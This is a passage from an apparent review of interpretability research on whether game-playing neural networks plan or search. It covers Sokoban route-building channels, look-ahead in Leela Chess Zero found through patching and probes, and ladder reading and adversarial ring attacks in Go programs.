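The last two terms of the update settle such choices. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this with a level that has two equally good routes for a box. The level below also has two equally good routes, with P for the player, B for the box and T for the target.

```
#######
#P....#
#.B...#
#..#..#
#...T.#
#######
```

The player can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The network would handle the choice as follows:

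1. The encoder activates both "down" and "right" at the box's square. It also starts fragments at the target, with "right" on the square to its left and "down" on the square above it.
2. "Down" spreads from the box towards the bottom row, while "right" spreads backwards from the target along that row. The two fragments meet at the corner and form the first route.
3. At the same time, "right" spreads from the box and "down" spreads upwards from the target, forming the second route.
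4. The box's square now belongs to both routes. Each direction strengthens itself through the weight s and weakens the other through w, so a small difference between them grows.
5. The weaker direction falls to zero at the box's square, and the network drops the route that starts with it.

This can happen within three rounds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that "down" starts at 0.55 and "right" at 0.45, that s = 2 and w = 1, and that values stay between 0 and 1. Ignoring the other terms, "down" becomes 2 × 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.65 and "right" becomes 2 × 0.45 − 0.55 = 0.35. The values are 0.95 and 0.05 after the second round, and 1 and 0 after the third. The process is called winner-takes-all because the option with a small lead ends up completely suppressing the other.

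In the researchers' level, both routes were about equally active at first, and one suppressed the other during the first two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Setting w to zero in the example with invented numbers has the same result, because both values then rise to 1.

The clearest evidence so far that the network compares alternatives is that it represents two incompatible routes at once, and the outcome depends on their relative strength. A route gains strength as its fragments connect, and the network tends to take the one that reaches the target first. This rough criterion usually favours short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues call the result "sort of a value function", though it differs from the training reward in ways that matter for the question of learned goals.

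The weights also suggest why the probes in their earlier study found no separate values for different plans. The network spreads a route's strength over the squares along the route, and may never combine those values into one number for the whole plan.

### From a route to a move

The player has to push the box along its planned route, so the network copies the "box down" route into a "player down" channel, shifted up one square to where the player has to stand. The player's channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the player to the box.

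Another set of channels, one for each direction, picks out the move planned for the player's current square. A further set spreads the chosen direction over the whole board, where the final layers can use it to select the action. After the move, the encoder uses the new positions of the player and boxes to cancel the part of the plan just completed, and the rest stays in place for the next step.

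### Testing the account

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether these channels hold the plan by clearing what different groups of channels had stored from earlier steps. They divided the 96 channels into 59 that they linked to planning and 37 others. Clearing the planning channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the others. Part of that gap could have come from the larger number of planning channels, so the researchers also cleared only 37 planning channels, chosen at random, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

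They also edited individual channels to make the player or a box move in a different direction. The table shows how often this worked, along with the results for the probes from their 2024 study.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action over the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next action | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
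| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Directions from the box probe | 82.5% |
| Directions from the player probe | 20.7% |

The channels score slightly higher than the probe for boxes, but the difference is within the margins of error, which are 2.1 points for the channels and 2.5 for the probe. The improvement for the player is much larger. The probe results match the more generous of the two counts in the earlier study, so the new scores probably use that count too. The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are evidence of how the network carries out a move, but they are little evidence of how it plans, because those channels come at the end of the process.

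In a more demanding test, the researchers used this account to fix a failure. On boards much larger than those used in training, activations weaken as a route gets longer, and the plan fades after about 10 to 15 squares. The researchers reasoned that stronger kernels should carry the plan further, so they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without further training. The modified network solved a 40 by 40 version of the level with the two walls, which the original network had failed to solve. On a zigzag level, the largest board the network could solve grew from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

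(The network's final layers only accept 10-by-10 boards. For larger ones, the researchers replaced them with a small probe that predicts the next action from the last layer's hidden state.)

The repair has limits. With a factor of 1.4, the plan in one test got stuck in a loop and the activations on other squares changed chaotically. Multiplying all the weights, or only those of the path channels, worked less well than the chosen change. The experiment is still strong evidence for the account because the researchers used the account to identify both the cause of the failure and a remedy.

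The researchers found the same structure in four more networks, which they trained from different random starts. An automatic method identified 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had extension kernels and both short-term and long-term channels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The counts are approximate because the method's labels for box and player channels had an F1 score of only 73.7% when compared with the researchers' own labels.

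In the original network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared early. For the first 10 million training steps, the weights between directions were close to zero. Over the next 9 million, each direction came to strengthen itself and suppress the others. The weights kept growing for the rest of the 2 billion steps, but the pattern did not change.

### Comparison with textbook bidirectional search

A bidirectional search works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet, which can greatly reduce the number of positions examined. If every position leads to three new ones and the solution is ten moves long, a search from one end may have to examine 3¹⁰, or 59,049, positions at the final depth, whereas two five-move searches reach only 3⁵, or 243, each.

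Shperberg, Morad and colleagues (2025) describe the general procedure in *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics*. The program keeps two lists of positions it has reached but not yet explored, one for each direction. It repeatedly chooses a direction, takes a position from that list and generates the positions next to it. A typical rule chooses the position with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is the estimated remaining cost. The program compares each new position with those on the opposite list. A match gives a complete solution, and the program records the lowest solution cost found so far as U. It also calculates a lower bound, LB, and stops when U ≤ LB. If the program has to find the cheapest solution, LB is a value that no solution's cost can be below.

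Bush and colleagues had already noticed a resemblance to bidirectional search when they saw decoded plans grow from both boxes and targets. The extension kernels explain this growth, but the details of the network's method differ considerably from bidirectional search.

| | Textbook bidirectional search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What it extends | Whole positions, kept in two lists | Directions on single squares, kept in shared maps |
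| Order of work | One position at a time, most promising first | All squares and all boxes at once |
| How the two halves join | The program finds the same position on both lists | Activity from both ends reaches the same squares |
| What happens to weaker options | They stay on a list and can be explored later | Negative values and inhibition suppress them |
| When it stops | When the best solution meets the bound | It has no such test and acts after every three rounds |

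The network plans each box's route on a map of squares, which avoids searching through the enormous number of combined positions of the player and all four boxes. However, routes that look good individually may not work together, as in the corridor levels. The network also is not guaranteed to find the best solution, or even to finish a plan before it moves. It runs a fixed three rounds per move, which helps explain why a pause improves its play.

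The network keeps no explicit list of candidate routes, which makes it harder to say whether this is search. It does carry out the component operations of search, since it generates routes, rejects those that hit obstacles and selects among the rest. But it cannot return to a route once all activity for that route has disappeared from the map.

The account also does not rule out every form of the bag-of-heuristics view, because each kernel is a simple local rule, such as "continue to the right unless something is in the way". But the network applies these rules on every square and in every round, and together they produce routes for boards that were not in its training data. This makes them much more like an algorithm than a collection of rules for particular patterns.

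### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues could not give a clear meaning to 21 of the 96 channels. They consider these channels not very useful to the network, but the channels may still contain part of the plan. Features of the board and future moves together predicted these channels' activity with a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.16 for features of the board alone.

Averaged over many channels, the extension kernels clearly show a route growing by one square in the right direction. But when the researchers plotted the individual kernels that connect one "box down" channel to another, most did not match this pattern. The average may correctly describe the kernels' joint effect, but it could hide other functions of individual kernels.

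The partial transition model covers how a push moves a single box, but it doesn't explain how the network chooses the order in which to move several boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first. This can save walking, but the researchers do not know what triggers the switch. They also found that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen route for no apparent reason.

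Research on mazes gives another reason for caution. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* reports that one recurrent network had approximately learned to fill in dead ends. But when the test mazes varied in more than size, the networks studied showed several kinds of failure, and it remained uncertain whether any had truly learned an algorithm. The larger Sokoban boards tested a change in size, but levels with unusual layouts or many interfering boxes might expose other failures.

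The weight analysis covers only the DRC. The ResNet that plays Sokoban does not reuse its weights in repeated rounds, so it may build its plan by a different procedure.

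## Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero's transformer chooses each move in a single pass through its 15 layers, whereas the Sokoban network can revise its plan over many rounds. The transformer learned from the results of tree searches, and Jenner and colleagues switched off the engine's search to test whether the network looks ahead without it.

### How the network scores a move

The network treats each square as a token. The input for a square gives the piece on it, if any, and whether that piece belongs to the player or the opponent. It also lists the squares that some kind of piece could reach from there in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn the geometry of the board from scratch.

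After the last layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for every square: a, which describes the square as the start of a move, and b, which describes it as the end. The score of a move from square s to square t is

score(s → t) = a_s · b_t.

The network calculates a score for all 64 × 64 pairs of squares, and each score depends directly on the final activations at only the two squares in the pair. It then discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves at the squares those moves involve.

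The original network also took earlier boards from the same game as input. Jenner and colleagues trained it to work without them, so that the researchers could alter a position without having to make up the moves that led to it. The network played as well as before. A bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network without search has reached a rating above 2600 in fast online games.

### Choosing the puzzles and corrupting the boards

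Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move. The first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line. Early results on puzzles like these were noisy, and Jenner suspected in a post about the project that many of the puzzles were easy to solve by pattern matching. The researchers therefore used a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, as a filter. It has only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

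- Little Demon 2 gave each of the player's moves in the best line a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which meant that the reply was fairly obvious and there was one third move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles were left, or 2.5% of the original set.

Activation patching also needs a second board for each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly lowered Little Demon 2's log-odds for it. From these, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's probabilities least overall. This method favours details of the position that affect Leela's choice of move but have little effect on the weaker network's. It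 also excludes changes that make the position much better for the player, since these often create a more attractive move elsewhere.

### A knight sacrifice, layer by layer

In the paper's main example, White checks the king by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4. The simplified position below contains the same combination. White's pieces are in capitals, with N for knight and K for king.

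```
8  . . . . . r . k
7  . . q . . . p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . N . . .
4  . . . R . . . .
3  . B . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

When the pawn on h7 captures on g6, it opens the column in front of Black's king to the rook. The bishop on b3 covers g8, the king's only other way out. If the rook could not give checkmate on h4, White would have given up a knight.

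The corrupted board for the paper's puzzle differs from the original at h6, which lies between the rook on h4 and the king. Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the corrupted board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time.

In an early layer, the largest effect came from h6, the only square where the inputs differ. In a late layer, it came from g6, because the network uses that square to score the knight move. Both results follow from the design of the network. In the middle layers, however, the largest effect came from h4, an empty square that plays no part in the knight's move. It matters because the rook will move there on White's next turn.

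The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves averaged only 0.55, even with the most influential square chosen separately for each puzzle.

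Patching also lowered the network's estimate of its chance of winning, so the effect extended beyond the part of the network that ranks moves.

### How information about the third move reaches the first

Information at h4 can affect the knight move's score only if it reaches the move's starting or destination square. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12, a head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

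In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting that weight alone to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. This cannot be the only route, because the network depended less on that weight in most puzzles.

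Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the later move. By inspecting attention patterns, the researchers found 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. A rook on h4 would attack along its row and column, so the "rook heads" could pass that information to the squares it would attack.

To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square in the attention heads for the type of piece that would move there. They left open the connection to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move. The log-odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or a random square, had little effect.

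This is the best evidence that the network uses a later move's consequences as well as its location. It doesn't show that the network represents the board position after that move.

### A probe for the move two turns ahead

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the third move from the activations. It has the same form as the calculation of an attention weight and gives each square y the score

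h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c,

where h_y is the list of activations at y, h_t is the list at the first move's target, and U, V and c are learned. The highest-scoring square is the probe's answer for where the third move will land. A second probe of the same kind finds the square the piece comes from.

After layer 12, the probe predicted the target square of the third move with 92% accuracy on puzzles not used to train it. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the board information that a random network preserves is not enough to explain the result. However, the puzzles were unusually well suited to the probe, since Leela solves them all and each has a fairly obvious reply.

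In the AXRP interview, Jenner said that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Removing the probe's direction often harmed the network's play, but random changes to the activations could harm it just as much. The researchers also had no experiment like the steering in Sokoban.

Some support comes from BT4, the newer Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues trained further without search. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down both BT4's attention and the blocks between attention steps into sparse features. They traced a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice and rook checkmate. Features for a rook attack were active at h4, and later features carried this information back to g6. This is a single example, but they found it with a different method and in a different network.

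### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the patching and probing to the fifth and seventh moves, counting the move the network is about to play as the first. Patching the fifth move's target affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, patching had small effects and the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz takes these results to mean that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

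L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move and, in some puzzles, from the seventh. It responds to similar patterns of moves whether they start now or two turns later. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism to look different distances ahead, although a few types of puzzle don't fit Cruz's description.

The results depend heavily on where the pieces land. Take a line of three moves:

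| What happens in the line | Effect of patching the third move's target |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strongest |
| All three moves land on different squares | Weaker |
| The player's third move captures the piece that has just replied | Weakest |

The knight sacrifice belongs in the first row. For the puzzle types in the other two rows, patching any single attention head had little effect. L12H12 also matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 is more important in lines that do not.

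The results for the opponent's moves are harder to explain. Cruz's probes predicted their target squares with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's moves also landed there. A program searching ahead needs the opponent's replies because they determine which follow-ups are possible. The network may use these replies in a way that patching one square doesn't detect, or it may treat an obvious reply as given and mainly compute the player's own moves.

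### Does the network compare different lines?

A network could look ahead along one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a move that generally seems safe. Jenner gives this as an example of look-ahead that arguably isn't search, because the network never compares two lines. The puzzles in the 2024 experiments each had one clearly best line, so the experiments could not show whether the network they tested compares lines.

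Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and there was a clear continuation after both. Further conditions to keep the relevant squares separate left about 600 puzzles out of more than four million. With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the target square of B's third move often made the network more likely to choose A's first move, and vice versa. Cruz concludes that the network considers both lines.

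The experiment suggests that the network represents later moves from two lines at once and that each supports its own first move. But it is weaker evidence than it looks that the network compares the lines, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose A and B are the only moves and have equal scores, so each has a probability of 50%. If patching lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises to 73% even though A's score hasn't changed. The two lines might not interact until the final step, where every policy network converts its moves' scores into probabilities.

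Lin and colleagues' results suggest that BT4 processes candidate moves separately. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two moves BT4 rated highest. On average, only 7% of all the features in the two sets appeared in both. When the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but features for the other move by less than 2%.

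On the AXRP podcast, Jenner described a more direct test of whether the network compares moves. The researchers set up puzzles in which either of two first moves would lead to checkmate. When they interfered with one of the moves, the network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, it fell by more than the separate effects would suggest. A search program that takes the value of the best available line would produce the same result. But the team tried this on only a few puzzles and did not run a systematic experiment.

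### The case for pattern recognition

Commenting on Jenner's post, p.b. proposed a different explanation, using the same knight sacrifice. The network may have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4.

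A network that recognised this pattern would have to check h4, because the pattern works only if the rook can land there. Patching h4 would disrupt its choice of move, and a probe might find the rook's move in its activations. According to p.b., the network could do all this without working through the sequence of moves. If none of its training games had contained a bishop blocking this checkmate, it would miss the block, whereas a network that looked ahead would find it by considering Black's replies to the check.

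Jenner answered that the two explanations lie on a spectrum. A rule might apply only to these exact squares, to their mirror images, to any rook checkmate on that column, or to rook checkmates in general, and it becomes more like an algorithm as it becomes more general. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads are involved in a broad range of positions. p.b. replied that recognising even a very broad pattern is different from calculating what happens next.

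They also discussed an experiment that could help separate the explanations. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to identify positions with a forced checkmate, but would remove one type of checkmate from the training data for the second task only. If the network could work through the moves and examine the result, it should still recognise those checkmates. p.b. expected the network to fail. Jenner expected it to succeed for a very narrow type and was unsure about broader ones, especially if the two tasks shared little of the network.

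In September 2024, p.b. tested Leela, without new training, on composed chess problems, which people design to be surprising and which often look unlike positions from real games. After checking the solutions and keeping only problems with a single winning move, p.b. had 1,895 of the original 193,704. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the remaining problems.

The network solved checkmate problems with longer solutions more often. Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% for the checkmate problems it solved and 30% for those it didn't, regardless of length. The estimate also fell towards zero when White was far behind in material, even in positions where White had a forced win and the network had picked the right first move. If the network had found those moves by working through to the checkmate, longer solutions should have been harder, and its estimate should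 have been high when it succeeded.

These results are good evidence that Leela doesn't usually solve such problems by calculating to the end, but weaker evidence against shorter or occasional look-ahead. Longer compositions may have less surprising first moves, as p.b. acknowledged. Jenner thought that many of the problems were too hard for Leela and that it had found natural-looking first moves without detecting why they worked. Filtering out problems that a weak network could also solve was meant to reduce such lucky guesses. On the puzzles in the 2024 paper, patching the later move's square lowered the estimated chance of winning, so the estimate for those puzzles depended on information about the follow-up.

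p.b. concluded that calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, while accepting that it might sometimes contribute. Jenner considered "ruled out" too strong for a test on such unusual positions, but agreed that look-ahead might explain only a small part of the network's strength.

### What the filtering leaves open

The filter also limits what the 2024 results can show. When Little Demon 2 fails a puzzle, the patterns it has learned are not enough to solve it. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could store many patterns that the smaller network has no room for. The puzzles that only Leela solves may therefore include some that require look-ahead and others that require more stored patterns.

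The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of those it kept, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much stronger in puzzles with such a reply, so the published averages would probably be lower for ordinary puzzles.

Jenner adds that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, where much of the network's strength comes from making good, unremarkable decisions. Even some of the filtered puzzles showed no effect. Jenner guesses that the network always does some look-ahead but often chooses its move using heuristics instead. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the experiments on puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong.

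*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* gives another reason to be careful with patching. It examined how a different chess network, the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, represents pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. Changing activations along a direction that represents pins altered the network's estimates of its winning chances. But changing them along a direction for a broader idea, that an attacking piece is lined up with the king, had a larger effect, and the recommended move rarely changed.

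Jenner and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they measured the correct move's score directly. Their comparison with 61 other squares is also a demanding test, though it can't rule out pattern recognition.

### Leela against the checklist

The table applies the earlier checklist for search and planning to Leela.

| What to look for | How well the evidence supports it in Leela |
|---|---|
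| Represents future actions | Well supported for the third move in selected puzzles, and progressively weaker up to the seventh |
| Uses them to choose the present move | Well supported in many of those puzzles, by patching squares and removing attention weights |
| Compares alternatives | Two lines can be present at once, but little shows that they interact before the final scores |
| Predicts consequences | Partly supported by the heads that follow how pieces move |
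| Improves with more computation | Untested, because the network has a fixed number of layers |
| Works on unfamiliar cases | Mixed: it finds many first moves in composed problems, but without a matching rise in its estimated chance of winning |

There is therefore good evidence that Leela looks ahead along a line of moves in tactical puzzles like those in the 2024 paper. A tree search would also have to choose the best continuation for the player at each of the player's turns and the worst for the player at each of the opponent's turns, then pass the resulting values back to the first move. The few puzzles with two checkmates are slight evidence that Leela chooses the best continuation at the player's turns. Nobody has found it choosing the worst one at the opponent's turns, which is harder to look for because the opponent's squares have no direct effect.

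## When look-ahead does not settle the move: chess and Go

A network can compute a winning line and still choose another move, because look-ahead is only one of several influences on its output. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of chess puzzles where this appears to happen. They studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, whose experiments covered only puzzles that the network solves. They used a version of the logit lens to read which move the network favoured at each layer.

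### A provisional move at every layer

To get move probabilities from each layer, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the activations for all 64 squares to the policy head. They then entered the layers in a tournament as separate players. The ratings rose from 351 for the input to 993 at layer 5, but had reached only 1082 by layer 10. They then climbed to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network, which has one more layer.

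The middle layers' moves are weak but follow a pattern. In one puzzle, the network first favoured queen moves, then captures, and by layer 9 moves that give check. At layer 12 it favoured a slower rook move. Only the final output ranked first the knight sacrifice that forces checkmate.

### Solutions found and lost

In other puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using Jenner and colleagues' filter, they collected 8,648 of them, alongside 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves were on the board. The network could therefore finish the winning line once the first move had been played for it.

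A middle layer might pick the right move without any look-ahead. In 76.9% of the forgotten puzzles the right move gives check, so a simple liking for checks would sometimes find it. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found similar results:

- Patching the target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect.
- Cutting the single connection in head L12H12 from the third move's target to the first move's target lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In one example, its probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.
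- A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

Another test links look-ahead more directly to the lost solutions. The researchers took puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the same connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, so look-ahead evidently helped to put it there. In the others, the information may have travelled by another route, or a heuristic may have been enough. The averages show that look-ahead is common in forgotten puzzles, but not that it produced the middle layers' answer in every one.

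In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the network's last attention step and loses that rank only in the final block of processing on each square.

### A preference for safe play

The lost moves tend to look risky. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. The filter favours sacrifices, so the first figure partly reflects the filter. Among 10,000 puzzles chosen without it, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

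In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. This test helps the network somewhat, because the move has already been played and each resulting position gets its own forward pass. The network can identify the better position one move later, but it may not have compared the two positions when it chose its move.

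To measure caution, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed scores for features such as king safety from an old version of Stockfish. If c(s) is the score of the present position s, and s_m is the position after move m, a layer's preference for that feature is

Δc = Σ_m π(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)],

where π(m) is the layer's probability for the move. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 20. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Early and middle layers leaned towards threatening the opponent, while late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

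The researchers then steered the network to reduce this caution. Using positions from ordinary play, they calculated the direction in the activations that would increase its preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted layer 13's activations in the opposite direction. The network then solved 92.4% of the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, up from 88.6%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before steering and failed 129 that it had solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

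This is good evidence that caution contributes to the lost solutions, but 71.7% probably overstates how many it suppressed. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so steering the network towards aggression should help even when no layer has found the solution. In the unfiltered set, the steered network solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they tested steering in only one and do not know how that network implements its caution.

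Leela learns to match the results of a tree search, not to solve puzzles, so the researchers checked whether this training objective favoured the safe moves. They ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The positions had probably never come up in training. The late layers may have learned to favour safe moves because this works well in ordinary games, where the final layer adds about 600 rating points, and may do the same in positions where it does harm.

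A researcher who finds look-ahead in a network therefore can't predict its moves from that alone, or infer its aims directly from its mistakes.

### A checkmate that receives 28.8%

Lin and colleagues found a similar reason for caution in BT4, the newer Leela network that they broke down into sparse features. To trace the pathway behind a candidate move, they removed each active feature in turn and kept those that most affected the move's probability. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, overlapping by only 1.6% when the network strongly favored one move and 8.4% when its top two moves were close.

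In the position they examined most closely, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a pawn capture and 26.1% to a different queen capture.

The network did represent what makes the checkmate work. Some features carried information about White's bishop, which protects the queen on h7, and another tracked which squares Black's rook defends. When the researchers altered the rook feature to indicate that the rook defended h7, the probability of the checkmating move fell to 9.3%.

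A white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the checkmate made BT4 less likely to choose the right move. Removing the pawn raised that move's probability to 91.7%, and suppressing the feature that detected the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defence in this position.

| Move | Score with the pawn | Score without the pawn |
|---|---|---|
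| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 2.04 | 3.59 |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −2.29 |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −1.42 |

The checkmate's score rose somewhat when the pawn was gone, but the other moves' scores fell by much more. A search program that looked one move ahead would have played the checkmate however it scored the other moves. In BT4, a winning move apparently still has to score higher than the alternatives to be chosen. Lin and colleagues chose this position as a case study, so it can't show how often such hesitation occurs.

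### Ladders in Go

Go is a different test of look-ahead. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points, and try to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

A ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty. In the diagram, X attacks and O tries to escape.

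```
. . . . . . . . .
. . X X . . . . .
. X O O X . . . .
. . X O O X . . .
. . . X O . . . .
. . . . X . . . .
. . . . . . * . .
. . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

O's only liberty is to the right of its lowest stone. If O plays there, the group has two liberties, and X fills one of them. The staircase continues until it reaches the edge of the board, where X captures the whole group. But if O already has a stone, called a ladder breaker, at the point marked *, the group connects to it and escapes.

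Reading a ladder means following a long sequence of moves in which nearly every reply is forced. A network could also judge the ladder by checking whether the defender has a stone on the diagonal, so a correct verdict doesn't show that it has worked through the moves.

KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, is a poor test of whether networks learn to read ladders, because its network's input already marks the stones that a ladder can capture and the moves that would catch an opponent in one (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The input also marks stones with one, two or three liberties. A probe that finds a ladder's outcome in KataGo may only be recovering part of this input. The network is also trained to predict the opponent's next move, so finding that move in its activations would be weak evidence that look-ahead had emerged on its own.

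### Probes and patching in Go networks

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used linear probes on two Go policy networks, one trained to imitate players and the other by reinforcement learning. Trained on 10,000 annotated games, the probes learned to predict which Go terms a person's comment on a position would mention. Small patterns of stones were easiest to find in early layers, and terms from the comments in later ones. The networks evidently represent ideas that human players use, but a term such as *atari*, a threat to capture on the next move, describes a position, not a planned sequence of moves.

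*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ladders directly, using two networks trained on human games. It compared a ten-block convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, with a version that had transformer blocks in place of three of the ten. The researchers froze both networks and trained an extra output on each to predict whether the defender would escape from a ladder. Accuracy was 59.15% for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the mixed one.

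The scoring counted uncertain predictions as wrong, so 59.15% may be further above chance than it looks. But Ju and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network. Transformer blocks can move information across the whole board in one step, which might make ladders easier to decode even with random weights. The result also doesn't show that either network uses this information to choose its moves.

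*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) did test what a network uses. It studied Leela Zero, a Go program whose network receives no information about ladders. Du made 50 pairs of boards, with a ladder breaker on only one board in each pair. The network typically gave the move that continues the attack a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one.

Du then patched activations from the boards with a breaker into the boards without one. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers accounted for 79.9% of the difference. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7%. Information in this network can travel only two points per layer in any direction, and channel 118 responded to the breaker about as early as that limit allows.

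This suggests that the network is more likely doing a quick check of the diagonal than reading the ladder move by move. Channel 118 behaved almost identically when Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder. The network also judged ladders less well when they started out longer or shorter than those in the test. Other channels seem to do the same job for ladders in the other three directions, so the network has apparently learned the check separately for each direction.

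Du's experiment shows that a distant stone affects the present move, but it doesn't test whether the network represents the moves in between. Nobody seems to have published a causal study of future moves in a Go network like Jenner and colleagues' study in chess. It is also unknown whether Go networks drop good moves in their late layers. Du applied a logit lens to Leela Zero, but measured only how closely each layer's decoded output matched the final output.

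### Rings that Go programs misjudge

The defeats of Go networks also provide evidence about what they have learned. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. The program loses to human amateurs, but it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all of 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

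KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. This helps explain why search was not enough. A tree search depends on the network's evaluation of the positions where its lines end, so if the network rates all the positions before the capture as won, little steers the search away from them.

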